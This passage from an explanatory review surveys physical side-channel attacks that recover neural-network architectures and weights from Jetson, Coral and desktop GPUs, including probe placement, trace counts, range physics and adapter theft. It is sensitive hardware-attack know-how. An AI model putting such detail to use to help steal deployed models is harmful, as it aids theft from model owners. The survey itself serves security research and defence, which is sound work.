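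TPUXtract also did not recover any weights, which the paper lists among its limitations. The attack yields an untrained network with the right layers, and the thief would still have to train it or find the weights some other way. The publicity was less careful about this. NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* announced a way to steal a model without hacking the device. Dark Reading's *With 'TPUXtract,' Attackers Can Steal Orgs' AI Models* went further and claimed that an attacker could "recreate a model in its entirety" and obtain its training data, though it acknowledges near the end that the thief would still need to train the network or get the weights elsewhere.

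Dark Reading also quotes Kurian as saying the team could recreate a network within a day. The paper reports about three hours per layer, nearly all of it spent recording templates. At that rate, eight layers would take a day, the 28-layer network three and a half days, and the 242-layer network about a month. Kurian and colleagues suggest testing the most likely designs first, which would be quicker, but they had not built such a search.

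### Weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, targeted the weights of models running on two Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. Manufacturers use these boards in products such as smart cameras and drones. Both have a graphics processor that runs many small tasks, called threads, in parallel. Earlier physical attacks on graphics processors had recovered model architectures but no weights.

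Before they could use CPA, Horvath and colleagues had to find out which totals the processor calculated and in what order. Nvidia's software for running networks is closed-source, so they worked this out from the machine instructions. They then had to find where and when each weight affected the signal. On a board they controlled, they recorded one set of runs with a weight held constant and another in which it changed at random. The weight leaked at any position and time where the two sets clearly differed. On the Jetson Nano, one of the best probe positions was beside the chip, between two capacitors in the power supply.

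The network was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of weights. The results were quite different on the two boards:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit whole numbers |
| Layers attacked successfully | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
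| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |

After recording the traces, Horvath and colleagues took another day or two to align them in time. Each 16-bit weight then took about six minutes of computing. One machine would need about 40 days to process all 9,564 parameters, though an attacker can divide the work among many machines.

The attack on the newer board needed fewer traces but recovered fewer weights. When the board processes 8-bit numbers, a single instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds all the products to the total. An attacker who cannot separate the products has to guess four weights at once, from more than four billion combinations. The first layer of this network used only one of the four positions, so the problem did not arise there. In a separate test on a fully connected layer, Horvath and colleagues solved it by setting three of the four inputs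 to zero, much as Treff and colleagues had done on a small ARM processor. To do this in a deeper layer, an attacker has to find network inputs that produce zeros in the right places, and Horvath and colleagues left open whether this would work in practice.

The network in this experiment was untrained, so its weights were random. Random weights are enough to show that the chip leaks, but the inputs to later layers may behave differently in a trained model. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised its customers to prevent physical access, but a company that sells cameras to the public has little control over who can physically access them.

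### Fewer traces from Tensor Cores

Larger networks usually run on a different part of an Nvidia processor, the Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Tensor Cores on the Jetson Orin Nano. The target network had two layers, each with 32 three-by-three filters of 8-bit weights, and they recovered all 288 weights of the first layer.

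Removing the heat sink exposes this chip's silicon. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the researchers could photograph the circuits inside and find the blocks that do the calculations. They placed their probe over or next to one of these blocks instead of searching the whole chip.

The main improvement was in the predictions. An Nvidia processor runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, which normally carry out the same instruction together. BarraCUDA predicted the activity of one thread and treated the rest as noise. In Kraken's network, one Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs, so the attacker can predict all 16 results for each candidate and add up the bits that flip:

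$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} \text{HD}(s_i, s'_i)$$

In this formula, $s_i$ is the old total for input $i$, $s'_i$ is the new one, and HD is the Hamming distance between them. The earlier toy example shows why this helps. Suppose the chip multiplies the weight 5 by 3, 9 and 11 at the same time, starting each total from zero. A single-thread model predicts only the four flips for the first product. A combined model predicts 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 flips, which is much closer to what the probe picks up.

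The chip uses the same weight several times during one run, as the filter moves across the image. Horvath and colleagues added together the predictions for two or three of these moments, combined the matching readings from each trace, and recalculated the correlation. In an example with three moments, the correct value of one weight ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

How many traces the attack needs in general is less clear. The paper first gives an average of 300,000 per weight for the warp method, then gives 100,000 in the next sentence and contrasts this with the "millions" needed for BarraCUDA. But the BarraCUDA paper reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, with millions only for the hardest weights and for the older board. The new method therefore needs about a third as many traces as the old one if the 100,000 average is right, and the same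 number if the 300,000 average is right. Even the same number would be an advance, because Tensor Cores do more work in parallel and Horvath and colleagues ran the chip at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. The figure of 10,000 comes from one favourable example and is not an average.

Kraken also reports detecting traces of weights from a desktop graphics card a metre away, but describes the attack as not yet practical.

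### What the attackers had to start with

Each of these attacks relied on access or knowledge that a thief might not have.

| Attack | Access to the hardware | Control of inputs | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues (CSI NN) | Chip package opened, probe above it | Known inputs | Software with no protection against side channels |
| Fillo and colleagues | Power measured on a development board | Chosen inputs | The architecture, the position of the multiplication, and a similar device to practise on |
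| Kurian and colleagues (TPUXtract) | Fan and heat sink removed, probe above the chip | Random inputs of known size | The software used to run the model, and the ability to load thousands of test models |
| Horvath and colleagues (BarraCUDA) | Heat sink removed, probe beside the chip | Known inputs for 16-bit weights, chosen inputs for most 8-bit ones | The architecture, an identical board, and the order of the calculations |
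| Horvath and colleagues (Kraken, near the chip) | Bare silicon, probe above or beside the circuits | Chosen inputs, mostly zeros | The order of the calculations and the layout of the chip |

The physical requirements are the easiest for an owner to meet. The owner can remove a heat sink with ordinary tools and keep the chip cool with an external fan. Opening the chip's package, as Batina and colleagues did, takes more skill and may use up a few spare units.

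Choosing the inputs may be harder on a finished camera than in the laboratory, where researchers send numbers straight to the network. The camera may accept pictures only through its lens, and then crop, resize and adjust them before the network receives them. An attacker who does not know exactly what those steps do cannot calculate the totals that CPA needs. They might be able to feed in data after the lens, or work out the steps from the camera's software, but either would take extra work.

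Finding a suitable practice device could also be an obstacle. Jetson and Coral boards are sold to developers, who can load any model they like, so a thief whose target contains the same chip could buy one and learn how the chip leaks. But the signal may still differ between a development board and a finished product because the surrounding circuits are different. TPUXtract needs a particularly close match because the attacker compares the target's trace directly with those of the test models. Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker could swap the unknown model for known ones on the same equipment. A manufacturer could prevent this by locking the device to its own software.

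In all five experiments, the researchers attacked models they had loaded themselves and could check every answer. In some cases, they could also make the board signal when a run began. None of them used these methods to recover a manufacturer's secret weights from a sealed retail product.

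## Why does distance matter, and from how far do electromagnetic attacks work?

A chip's electromagnetic signal weakens very quickly over the first few centimetres and much more slowly after that. Researchers have identified the layers of neural networks from five metres away by picking up the strong signal that accompanies a graphics card's memory traffic. The signal from an individual weight is far weaker. The Kraken team detected it on a desktop graphics card from a metre away, but could estimate a weight only by assuming they already knew the seven before it.

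### Near field and far field

A changing current in a chip's wiring creates electric and magnetic fields around it. Close to the wiring, in the near field, most of the energy flows out and back again as the current changes direction. A small part escapes as radio waves, which are almost all that remains farther away, in the far field.

The magnetic field beside a loop of wiring much smaller than the wavelength has three parts, which shrink at different rates. Apart from a shared factor, their sizes at distance $r$ are:

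$$\frac{1}{r^3}, \qquad \frac{2\pi}{\lambda r^2}, \qquad \frac{4\pi^2}{\lambda^2 r}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Very close to the loop, the $1/r^3$ part is by far the largest, so doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth. Far away, the $1/r$ part is the largest, and doubling the distance only halves the field. All three parts are equal at $r = \lambda/2\pi$, so engineers use that distance as the boundary for small sources.

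In Kraken's long-range test, Horvath and colleagues listened at 2.565 GHz, the standard boost frequency of the card's processor. The wavelength at that frequency is 11.7 centimetres, which puts the boundary at 1.9 centimetres. For a tiny loop in empty space, the three parts combine like this:

| Distance from the loop | Field strength compared with 1 mm away | Loss since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
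| 1 cm | About 1,100 times weaker | 1,100-fold |
| 10 cm | About 35,000 times weaker | 31-fold |
| 1 m | About 350,000 times weaker | 10-fold |
| 10 m | About 3.5 million times weaker | 10-fold |

The field loses most of its strength within a hand's width of the hardware. Moving from one metre away to ten weakens it by at most another factor of ten. Real hardware doesn't follow this pattern exactly, because metal parts can block the field or carry it further.

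Horvath and colleagues calculated the boundary with a different formula, $2D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the largest dimension of the source. They used the 2.5-centimetre silicon die as the source and a wavelength rounded to 12 centimetres, which gives about 1 centimetre. Engineers use this formula for sources longer than about half a wavelength, such as dish antennas. Waves from different parts of such a source travel different distances to the receiver and arrive out of step, and the formula gives the distance beyond which this hardly matters. The die is shorter than half a wavelength, so $\lambda/2\pi$ suits it better. The choice makes no practical difference here because the antenna was at least 25 centimetres away.

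A bigger uncertainty, which Horvath and colleagues acknowledge, is that the circuit board may act as an antenna, rather than the die alone. For a source 30 centimetres long, roughly the length of a large graphics card, $2D^2/\lambda$ puts the boundary at about 1.5 metres, and all of Kraken's measurements would fall inside it. Even so, most of the energy at those distances would already be travelling outwards, so the steep $1/r^3$ loss would not apply.

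The boundary also depends on frequency. At 100 kHz, the wavelength is three kilometres and the boundary, $\lambda/2\pi$, is almost 480 metres away, so the field of a small loop falls as $1/r^3$ throughout an ordinary building. This helps explain why Maia and colleagues put their magnetic sensor on the power cable when they measured slow changes in the current to a graphics processor.

### What a weaker signal costs

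Correlation power analysis (CPA), the guess-and-compare method behind most attacks on weights, can make up for a weak signal with more traces. A wrong guess will always match a set of noisy traces slightly by chance. With $N$ traces, this chance correlation is typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.01 for 10,000 traces. The correct guess stands out only if its own correlation, $\rho$, is several times larger. An attacker who wants it to be five times larger needs:

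$$N \approx \left(\frac{5}{\rho}\right)^2 = \frac{25}{\rho^2}$$

The 25 depends on the number of candidates and on how certain the attacker wants to be, but the number of traces still grows as $1/\rho^2$.

Information theory leads to the same rule. *One for all* (Mangard, Oswald and Standaert, 2011) links the number of traces an attack needs to mutual information, which measures how much a trace reveals about the secret. For a weak signal in random noise, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation, $\rho^2$, so halving the correlation leaves each trace with a quarter of the information.

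If the noise is constant and much stronger than the signal, the correlation is proportional to the signal's strength. Suppose an attacker starts with a correlation of 0.05 and needs 10,000 traces. If the signal becomes five times weaker, the correlation drops to 0.01 and the attacker needs 250,000 traces, or 25 times as many. At ten runs of the model per second, the recording time rises from 17 minutes to seven hours. The increase is smaller when the signal starts out strong. If it starts out as strong as the noise, the same fivefold drop requires 13 times as many traces.

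In the far field, where the signal falls as $1/r$, an attacker needs 25 times as many traces at five metres as at one. In the near field, where it falls as $1/r^3$, doubling the distance multiplies the number of traces needed by 64, which is why attackers position their probes so carefully.

The steep loss also lets an attacker who is close enough single out one part of the chip. A probe 0.3 millimetres above one multiplying unit picks up that unit's field about 1,000 times more strongly than the field of a similar unit 3 millimetres away. From a metre away, both units are at practically the same distance and the antenna receives them equally strongly, so the attacker can measure only the combined signal from the whole chip.

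More traces do not necessarily solve that problem. Brosch and colleagues found that CPA failed against eight or more parallel units when they measured the chip's total power draw, which mixes the units' signals much as a distant antenna would. Extra traces would make the estimates of the misleading correlations more precise but would not change their ranking.

Brosch and colleagues estimated from simulations that the variance of the targeted unit's signal must be at least 4.5% of the variance of the other activity. They concluded that a local probe on their real chip would need to isolate four units or fewer. Kraken partly avoids this problem by combining predictions when many calculations share a weight, so some attacks from a distance may still be possible even if the attacker can't isolate a unit.

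### Why layers are easier to detect than weights

When a network moves from one layer to the next, the graphics processor (GPU) changes how it reads and writes memory. Some layers move large blocks of data and then calculate for a while, and others make short, frequent transfers. Each transfer switches many wires at once, and a layer can last for milliseconds. A weight, by contrast, affects only a few bits at a time, and each clock cycle on a processor running at 2.565 GHz lasts less than half a billionth of a second.

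The memory also has a clock, which emits a steady radio signal. Memory traffic makes this signal stronger or weaker, much as a voice changes the strength of an AM radio broadcast. The attacker can distinguish the layers from the pattern of traffic alone, without knowing what the data is.

Horvath and colleagues found that their card radiated much more strongly at its memory frequency than at its processor's clock frequency. They used the weaker signal because it comes from closer to the calculations and seemed more likely to carry traces of individual weights. They expect attacks from further away would need a specialised antenna.

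In 2022, Liang, Zhan and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the stronger signal's reach in *CLAIRVOYANCE*. They recorded the signal from an Nvidia RTX 2080 two metres away, first in the open and then through a 16-centimetre drywall partition. To limit radio interference, manufacturers vary the memory clock's frequency, which spreads the signal out and makes it harder to pick up. Liang and colleagues learned the pattern of variation from their own GPU and reversed it in the recordings.

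They could then recognise layers by eye. Convolutional layers began with a spike of memory traffic, then formed an arc and ended with a gap, while fully connected layers looked more even. The length of a layer's segment helped reveal its settings. For a fixed input size and three-by-three filters, a layer with 32 filters lasted about 14,200 samples, compared with 27,500 for 64 filters and 52,800 for 128. Some combinations of settings took almost the same time, so an attacker would have to compare several runs to tell them apart.

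Liang and colleagues describe this work as preliminary. They had difficulty identifying short operations such as ReLU and could not distinguish the layers when the network processed very small images. They also say the method cannot steal a model's weights.

### ModelSpy: architectures from across a room

ModelSpy automated this kind of analysis and extended its range. Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented it in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, where the paper won a Distinguished Paper Award, according to Popular Science. The antenna and receiver fit in a 20-litre backpack. The attacker does not touch the target, run software on it or send it any inputs.

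ModelSpy uses a neural network to do what Liang and colleagues did by eye. The network divides a recording into short time steps, predicts which type of layer was running at each step, and then estimates that layer's settings. It uses the whole recording, so the clearer parts help it interpret the noisier ones. ModelSpy reduces each recording to 10,000 readings per second, and a 2.565 GHz processor would go through more than 250,000 clock cycles between readings. Smoothing on that scale removes noise, but it also blurs together the individual calculations that an attacker would need to separate to recover weights.

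Training the network required many recordings labelled with the layer running at each moment. Labelling radio recordings by hand would have been slow, so Xiao and colleagues mostly used logs of GPU memory activity, which rise and fall in much the same way as the radio signal. They ran 2,300 architectures on their own GPUs and logged the activity with Nvidia's software, which supplied the labels automatically. The network then needed radio recordings of only 260 more architectures. Its accuracy at identifying layers was 97.6%, compared with 92.5% without the logs.

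Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy on another 260 architectures that it had not seen before. They used five consumer GPUs, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti, with the antenna a metre away unless they were testing other distances. ModelSpy identified the layer correctly in 97.6% of time steps, which the paper calls layer segmentation accuracy. It got 94.0% of the hyperparameters right. They then varied the conditions, mostly using the RTX 3060 Ti:

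| Condition | Layer segmentation | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| All five GPUs | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| RTX 3060 Ti, no wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the target | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna 5 m away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Antenna 7 m away | 42.3% | Shown only in a graph |
| Trained on a different GPU of the same generation | 85.5% (40 series), 91.6% (30 series) | 79.6% (40 series), 84.1% (30 series) |
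| Trained on a GPU of the other generation | 70.5% | 67.7% |

The 97.6% is a share of running time, so layers that run longer count for more. Xiao and colleagues also counted how many layers someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn ModelSpy's predicted sequence into the true one. The average was 0.14 changes per layer of the original network, or about 14 for a 100-layer network. Variants of AlexNet, a fairly simple image classifier, needed 0.046 changes per layer, while ResNet-101, a much deeper one, needed 0.20. This measure covers only the order of the layers, so it does not show whether ModelSpy found the connections that skip over some of them.

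A method can label most time steps correctly and still make many errors in the sequence of layers. When Xiao and colleagues adapted the method that Maia and colleagues had used on a power cable, it labelled 87.1% of time steps correctly, but the recovered sequence needed 0.49 changes per layer, or about one for every two layers. ModelSpy labelled a similar share of time steps correctly at five metres, 86.7%. The paper doesn't give the number of changes at that distance, and ModelSpy may make different mistakes, but its recovered sequence could be much less accurate than its time-step labels.

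Small mistakes in a recovered design may not matter much to a thief, because a slightly different design can often do the same job about as well. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image classifiers from the recovered designs and trained them on the same data as the originals. The copies' accuracy was within one percentage point of the originals'. A real thief, however, would have to find suitable training data.

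Xiao and colleagues also used the recovered designs to make pictures that fooled the original models about 20 percentage points more often than pictures made with a mixture of standard networks.

### A sudden drop after five metres

ModelSpy labelled 86.7% of time steps correctly at five metres, but only 42.3% at seven. Radiated waves weaken by only 29% over those two metres, so accuracy probably fell this sharply because the signal was already close to the noise level and became hard to distinguish from it. Xiao and colleagues put the useful range at six metres.

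That limit applies to their antenna and method. ModelSpy used short recordings, 0.12 seconds long on average. An attacker who could record the same model many times should be able to reduce the noise by aligning and averaging the recordings. By the same reasoning as for CPA, moving from five metres to seven would take about twice as many recordings, which are easy to collect if the model runs all day. Xiao and colleagues do not report trying this. Their attack did work from more than 10 metres in a preliminary experiment with a parabolic antenna, but they give no accuracy figures.

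The same drop in signal affects how the wall results should be interpreted. At short range, the signal is strong enough that losing some of it in concrete barely affects accuracy. The same wall could make much more difference to an attacker who is already near the limit of the attack's range.

ModelSpy also depends on having a similar GPU to train on. Its accuracy was much lower when the training and target GPUs came from different generations. When trained only on models run with PyTorch, a common AI toolkit, ModelSpy correctly labelled 66.9% of time steps on models run with TensorFlow, a rival toolkit. Training on both raised this to 95.0%. An attacker can prepare for popular combinations of GPU and toolkit in advance, but unusual layers remain a problem because ModelSpy can recognise only the layer types and settings it was trained on.

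In these experiments, each target GPU processed between 64 and 784 pictures at once, which keeps the GPU busy and makes each layer take longer. A busy data centre might group requests in a similar way, but a doorbell camera may process one picture at a time. Large pictures can partly compensate for processing fewer at once. Liang and colleagues could still pick up a usable signal from a single picture of 96 by 96 pixels.

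### Kraken: weights from a metre away

Horvath and colleagues targeted the weights themselves. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model from Meta, on an unmodified RTX 4090, a high-end desktop graphics card. They placed an antenna 25 centimetres from the chip with the computer's glass panel removed, and then 100 centimetres away with the glass in between.

The researchers first tested whether the weights affected the signal by comparing runs with a constant weight to runs with a random one, as in BarraCUDA. With 300,000 traces, the two sets differed clearly at certain moments, so the signal did depend on the weight. In one of these tests, at 25 centimetres, the model processed 128 copies of the same input at once. This repetition may strengthen the signal, whereas a real service would normally be handling different requests.

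This kind of test shows that information is leaking, but not that anyone can recover it. The researchers set the weight themselves and only had to detect that changing it changed the signal, whereas an attacker has to work out an unknown value.

Horvath and colleagues tried that next, from a metre away and through the glass. They chose one weight from each of three tables in the model's first layer. The chip adds up eight products before storing a total, so every total depends on eight weights. To make the problem manageable, the researchers assumed the attacker already knew the first seven. They also knew roughly how large the weights in that layer were, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth.

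They recorded two million traces (500 for each of 4,000 inputs) and averaged the repeats to reduce noise. CPA then ranked all the possible values for each weight. The correct value came first for one of the three weights, fifth for another and twelfth for the last. A random ranking would put it around 2,550th on average, so the signal contained information about the weights. However, only one of the three top-ranked values was correct, and a thief could not tell which.

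Without the seven known weights, the attack becomes much harder. Horvath and colleagues calculate that if an attacker could hold the other seven products constant, finding one weight would mean searching up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or almost 18 trillion. Holding them constant is difficult because a language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer, so users cannot choose those numbers freely. The researchers raise the possibility of using a laser to force values inside the chip, but an attacker who can do that no longer needs a long-range attack.

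The paper concludes that exploiting this leak is not yet practical. Its figures also give a rough idea of how distance affects the number of traces needed. One million traces from 25 centimetres gave better results than two million from 100 centimetres. The $1/\rho^2$ rule predicts that moving four times as far away in the far field would require 16 times as many traces. The results fit that prediction but are not a good test of it, because the glass was present only at the longer distance.

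### Whether this could reach a data centre

None of these studies tested a data-centre installation. ModelSpy and Kraken targeted individual consumer cards, and data centres differ in ways that mostly make attacks by outsiders harder.

The most obvious difference between cloud and edge hardware is how close an attacker can get. ModelSpy labelled 86.7% of time steps correctly from 5 metres away. Suppose a stranger can get no closer than 50 metres to a rack in a data centre. Even in empty space, the signal would be ten times weaker at that distance. To compensate, the attacker could average about 100 times as many recordings, or use an antenna that collects 100 times as much power. One of ModelSpy's antennas was a flat panel 20 centimetres on each side, so a panel with 100 times the area would be two metres on each side. That is large, but it would fit behind an upstairs window across the road.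 Metal racks and the building itself would weaken the signal further, and some operators deliberately shield their facilities.

A larger antenna would also pick up signals from more than one GPU. A data centre may have thousands of GPUs of the same type, all emitting signals at nearly the same frequencies. If 100 similar GPUs are equally busy and about equally far away, the target contributes about one hundredth of the power that reaches the antenna. Even one busy Wi-Fi access point reduced ModelSpy's accuracy by almost nine percentage points.

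The attacker could try to separate the GPUs by direction, but at ModelSpy's frequency of 5 GHz, an attacker 50 metres away would need an antenna, or a row of linked antennas, about 30 metres across to distinguish two cards 10 centimetres apart. The cards' clocks may run at slightly different speeds, which could help tell them apart, but these experiments did not test that either.

Large models complicate the attack further because operators often split them across several GPUs. Each GPU then emits a signal for only part of the network, and the attacker has to work out which parts belong together. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas but leave the problem to future work. Even so, a clear recording of one block could reveal much about the rest of a language model's architecture, because these models usually repeat the same kind of block dozens of times.

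The attacker would also need suitable hardware to train the attack on. The consumer cards in these tests have separate memory chips around the processor. Many data-centre GPUs have memory in the same package as the processor, so the connections are shorter and may radiate less. ModelSpy lost so much accuracy between two generations of consumer card that an attacker could not expect a version trained on desktop hardware to work on these data-centre GPUs.

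Most of these obstacles are smaller for someone inside the building. A technician in the aisle can stand within a metre or two of a server, well inside the range at which ModelSpy worked. An antenna 10 centimetres from one card and a metre from a similar card in the next rack would receive the nearer card's waves about ten times more strongly. A hidden receiver could also record for days, making it much easier to collect millions of traces. The technician would still have to deal with interference from neighbouring GPUs in the same server, and for now would probably recover only part of an architecture and no weights.

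Long-range attacks are more plausible when the hardware is outside a data centre but the attacker cannot touch it. Xiao and colleagues imagine someone posing as maintenance staff in the corridor outside an AI company's office, with the antenna in a backpack. They also point to computers installed in lamp posts, where there may be room for a larger antenna and less surveillance. A hospital's server could be just as exposed if only a wall separates it from a waiting room. In such places, a model may run on a single GPU, with few others nearby to hide its signal.

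## Can physical leakage reveal a whole modern model?

Published methods cannot yet recover a whole modern model from physical leakage. In simulation, even an attacker with perfect measurements failed to copy a 21-layer image classifier. At a realistic noise level, the same method got most of a trained network's first layer wrong. But a thief may be satisfied with an approximate copy, a few layers or a small set of added weights, all of which take less work.

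### An attacker with perfect measurements

Most of this evidence comes from *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, in which Qaiss and colleagues simulated correlation power analysis (CPA) instead of measuring a chip. For each weight, their attacker received either the exact number of ones in the running total (the Hamming weight) or the exact number of bits that had just flipped (the Hamming distance), without noise or interference from other calculations. The attacker knew the architecture and did not have to recover the settings of the normalisation steps between layers.

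The main target was a trained network with eight layers and about 550,000 weights. It sorts small pictures into ten classes with 84.45% accuracy. The attacker worked through the weights in the order the chip uses them, using each recovered weight to predict the next total.

With an equally perfect view of AES, a widely used cipher, an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to find the whole key. But for the eight-layer network, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly. A small change in a cipher's key scrambles everything that follows, by design, so a wrong guess soon produces wrong predictions of the leakage. In a neural network, two nearly equal weights produce nearly equal results, and the chip's rounding erases some of the differences.

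### How rounding hides a weight

The network used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about three significant decimal digits. A simplified example is a calculator that keeps exactly three digits and rounds after every step. Suppose the true weight is 0.512, the input is 7, and the attacker wants to rule out the candidate weights 0.513 and 0.100. Multiplying the three weights by the input gives 3.58, 3.59 and 0.70.

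| Total before this step | New total if the weight is 0.512 | If it is 0.513 | If it is 0.100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 3.59 | 0.70 |
| 41.2 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 41.9 |
| 4,120 | 4,120 | 4,120 | 4,120 |

When the total is already 41.2, the calculator stores the same result for 0.512 and 0.513, so both produce the same signal. When the total is 4,120, the product is too small to change the total, so the trace contains no information about the weight.

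Totals tend to grow as the chip adds more products, so weights late in a long sum are the hardest to recover. Qaiss and colleagues compared each weight with the adjacent 16-bit number that was harder to distinguish from it. Rounding in the multiplication alone gave both numbers the same product for about a quarter of the inputs. The totals matched for about half of the inputs for the second weight in a sum, and for almost all inputs for weights late in the longest sums. The attacker has to collect traces until enough of them come from inputs that give different totals.

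### Why deeper layers are harder

CPA also needs varied inputs. In the earlier example, an attacker used six different inputs to find that a weight was 5. Suppose the same weight were deep in a network and its input were always 0 or 1. Every candidate from 1 to 7 would predict no 1 bits for an input of 0 and at least one 1 bit for an input of 1. Correlation does not depend on the size of that step, so all seven candidates would match the signal perfectly, and collecting more traces would not separate them.

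Real layers are rarely that extreme, but they tend in the same direction. A classifier gradually discards information that does not help it choose a class, and ReLU turns every negative total into zero. In the larger networks that Qaiss and colleagues tested, some deep weights received so few different inputs that collecting more traces barely helped.

ReLU can also hide a weight's sign. If none of a neuron's inputs is negative, reversing the signs of all its weights reverses the sign of every running total. The sign occupies one bit, so the number of ones shifts by the same amount each time, and a constant shift doesn't affect correlation. In the attacker's copy of the eight-layer network, this sometimes reversed the signs of all the weights for one class in the last layer. The attacker could detect the mistake with a few labelled pictures, because the copy consistently got that class wrong.

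Experiments on untrained networks can therefore give misleading results. The BarraCUDA attack on Nvidia's Jetson boards used random weights and random inputs. When Qaiss and colleagues gave their eight-layer network similar random weights, its totals became too large for the 16-bit format from the fourth layer on, and the attack recovered nothing past about that point. On the trained network, real pictures, which a camera's owner can easily supply, worked much better than random ones in the deeper layers.

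### Copies that are good enough

An attacker rarely needs to recover every bit of a model. With 5,000 traces, an attacker who could see flipped bits made a copy of the eight-layer network that was about as accurate as the original, even though some weights were wrong. An attacker who could see only the number of ones needed 20,000 traces. The copy was also as useful as the original network for designing images that fool the original.

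Weights are hard to recover, and small errors in them often disappear, because different values can produce the same result. If one weight is wrong in its last digit, rounding usually removes the difference within a few additions. ReLU outputs zero for every negative number, so a slightly wrong negative number gives the same result as the right one.

Qaiss and colleagues then attacked two larger image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, still without noise:

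| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces for a copy as accurate as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test network | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. Within VGG-11, the attacker needed about 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth.

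VGG-11 also required a better way to choose which position in a picture to use for each weight, because the inputs to a convolutional filter vary more at some positions than at others. In a test with 40,000 traces, the attack failed when it always used the same position. When it used the position with the most varied inputs for each weight, the copy matched the original's accuracy of 92.78%.

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. Two successes and one failure are thin evidence for a general rule, but they allow a rough estimate. Going from 8 layers to 11 took four times as many traces, and at that rate 21 layers would take about two million. The attempt on ResNet-18 failed at the second-to-last layer after about 2,400 GPU hours, worth more than $5,000. Processing ten times as many traces might cost $50,000. A determined company with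 perfect measurements could afford that.

It is uncertain whether language models follow the same pattern. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that their techniques would scale to language models, which are much deeper than the networks they tested. But those networks choose among only ten classes, while a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, so its deeper layers may have to preserve more variety.

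### What realistic noise does

If each bit of a 16-bit total flips about half the time, the number of flips typically differs from its average of eight by about two. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to this signal. With a typical noise value of 4, extracting a working copy of the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces, 40 times as many as without the noise. With a value of 8 it took about 400,000, and with 16, 800,000 were not enough.

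A simulation of BarraCUDA's experiment, used to estimate the noise in a real attack, produced a success rate consistent with the published one when the noise was set to 850. A signal that varies by 2 in noise of 850 has a correlation of about 0.0024, so the $25/\rho^2$ rule gives roughly 4.5 million traces for one weight. Candidates that closely resemble the correct weight raise this number.

They then used this noise level to attack a trained EfficientNet-B0, the image classifier from the BarraCUDA experiment, with realistic pictures and 12.24 million traces. They recovered the exact values of about 293 of the 864 weights in the first layer (33.9%) and five of the 288 in the second (1.74%).

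The calibration run had reached 85.8% and 76.4% in the same two layers, but its weights were random and the attacker received the correct earlier weights and inputs at every step. Neither condition held for the trained network, so the comparison does not show how much each one contributed.

A real attacker may get better results. The exact-match score counts a weight as wrong even if only its last digit is off, and the noise value comes from a single earlier attack. The later Kraken attack predicted 16 calculations at once, while BarraCUDA predicted one. If the 16 results varied independently, their combined signal would vary four times as much, which could cut the number of traces by a factor of 16. That would help with noise but would not restore information lost to rounding or add variety in the deeper layers.

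### The value of the first few layers

A thief whose attack fails partway can keep the recovered layers and train the rest. The thief can tell when the attack starts failing because the best guess for each weight no longer stands out from the other guesses.

Qaiss and colleagues tested this on all three networks. They kept some recovered layers, replaced the others with untrained ones and trained the result on up to 50,000 labelled pictures. Keeping more layers reduced the number of pictures they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The resulting copies were also better for designing pictures that fool the original.

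The comparison was with a network trained from scratch, which may overstate the attack's benefit. The first layers of image classifiers usually detect edges, colours and simple textures, and an attacker can get similar layers from a free public model. Physical attacks on Jetson boards have recovered only one or two early layers, so the benefit for an ordinary camera model could be small. It could be larger for a model that processes unusual data, such as signals from a specialised medical sensor, if no public model exists for that data.

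### Stealing only an adapter

Many developers start with a public model and specialise it with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues argue that a thief who can download the public model needs to extract only the adapter.

LoRA leaves a table of weights, $\mathbf{W}$, unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

$$\mathbf{W}' = \mathbf{W} + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}$$

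If $\mathbf{W}$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. If $\mathbf{B}$ has only 8 columns and $\mathbf{A}$ only 8 rows, together they contain 64,000 weights. The number 8 is called the adapter's rank.

That is a large reduction, but many weights would still have to be recovered. A model with 32 layers and two adapted tables in each would have about 4.1 million adapter weights, more than 400 times as many as BarraCUDA extracted. These weights would be spread across all 32 layers. Depth should be less of a problem than it is for an unknown network, because a thief who has the public model can estimate the inputs to a deep layer before recovering any of the adapter. BarraCUDA did not test this on an adapter.

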